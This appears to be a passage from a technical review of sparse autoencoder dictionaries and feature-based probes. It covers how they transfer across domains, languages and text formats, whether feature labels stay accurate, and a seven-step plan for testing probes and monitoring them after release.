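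In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. On medical text, the specialised dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance at the same L0. The specialised features, which included one for infectious mononucleosis, also scored as easier to interpret in both human and automated evaluations.

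They also tested what the reconstructions missed by fitting a linear map from the activation x to the dictionary's error, x − x̂. If the map predicts the error well, the dictionary has missed linearly readable information that a better dictionary might capture. The predictable part of the error was smaller for the medical dictionaries.

Part of the gain may come from format. O'Neill and colleagues put all the questions, options and answers into one layout, so their dictionaries needed few features for layout, while Gemma Scope has to cover everything from poems to web addresses. A test on doctors' notes would show how much of the advantage comes from the medical content. A specialised dictionary still looks worthwhile for someone who works only with specialised text, since 50 million tokens is a small training run.

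The most common mismatch is training a dictionary on documents and then applying it to chat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of GPT-4o, trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base model, using documents like those in the model's own training data. It then applied the dictionary to conversations with later versions of the model. Both the model and the text changed, so if a feature behaves differently, it is hard to tell which change is responsible. Running the base model on the same conversations would separate the two effects.

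Ordinary documents also lack the turn markers and other special tokens of chat text. *Breaking the Block* (2025), on dictionaries for instruction-tuned models, reports reconstruction error on special tokens separately. This is sensible because these tokens are too few to affect the average much, and they may be the ones whose activations a researcher wants to read.

### Classifiers built on features

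If features stand for general concepts, a classifier built on them should transfer better than a plain probe. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with ready-made Gemma Scope dictionaries. They added up each feature's strength over the text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression on all the features.

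Classifiers trained on English toxic comments had F1 scores 15–20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. The feature classifiers scored highest, but their scores varied more between languages and layers than those of probes on the raw activations. So some of what the features capture carries over between languages, but not enough to replace training data in the target language. The "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found is an extreme case, since it never fired on the French phrase.

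The comparison is also biased towards the features, because the classifiers built on them use every token, while the plain probes use only the last one. That difference explained most of the features' apparent advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

In a second task, Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether Gemma-2-9B-IT would answer a factual question correctly. F1 was above 0.8 when the prompt included the right background passage, and fell by about 20% when the passage was missing or wrong. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success about as well as the larger model's own features did. The researchers see this as promising for monitoring large models with small ones. But a small model's activations contain nothing about the large model's state, so its features must reflect something about the question, perhaps its difficulty. Such a classifier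 would be of little use for spotting when a model is unsure of an easy question.

### Do the labels still fit?

Suppose feature 4021 has the label "wine, including grapes, vineyards and bottles", and the label is accurate for web pages. In dermatology notes, the feature might fire on "port-wine stain", a type of birthmark. In code, it might fire on Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux. If only 5 of the 50 passages that activate the feature in the notes are about the drink, the label fits 10% of them, although the feature hasn't changed.

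There is little direct evidence on how often labels stop being accurate on a different kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues found that label scores for the same features agreed poorly across text collections, but this does not show which labels have become wrong. Gallifant and colleagues list the stability of labels across kinds of text as future work. Until someone measures it, a label from web text is best treated as a guess about any other kind of text.

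### A test plan

1. Hold out whole datasets. With five datasets, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each has been the fifth. Report the worst result as well as the average, because scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.55 average a respectable 0.86.
2. Change the format and length while keeping the property the same. For French, that could mean raw paragraphs, chat messages, and one French sentence in a long English document. Both classes need to appear in every format, or the probe can learn the format instead.
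3. Include examples in which the likely shortcuts point the wrong way, such as true answers that disobey the prompt. Run a text-only classifier on the same splits, and see whether it transfers equally well.
4. Set the cut-off on data unlike the test data, and fix it before looking at the test results. Then report missed positives and false alarms for each dataset separately, since AUROC doesn't show whether the old cut-off still works.
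5. For a dictionary, compare explained variance and L0 on the old and new text, with special tokens counted separately. Check whether a linear map can predict the reconstruction error. Look for features that fire far more or less often than before.
6. For labels, run the same detection check as for a new model, with passages from the target text. Read the passages for any feature that a conclusion depends on.
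7. Keep testing after release. Track how often the probe raises an alarm and how its scores are spread, since a sudden change in either often means that the text has changed. Have people check a sample of alarms. Missed positives are harder to find when they are rare, so regularly run known positives in current formats through the system. If it catches all of 100, the miss rate for positives of that kind is probably below 3%. Repeat the whole plan whenever the model, the chat template or the typical length of the text changes.
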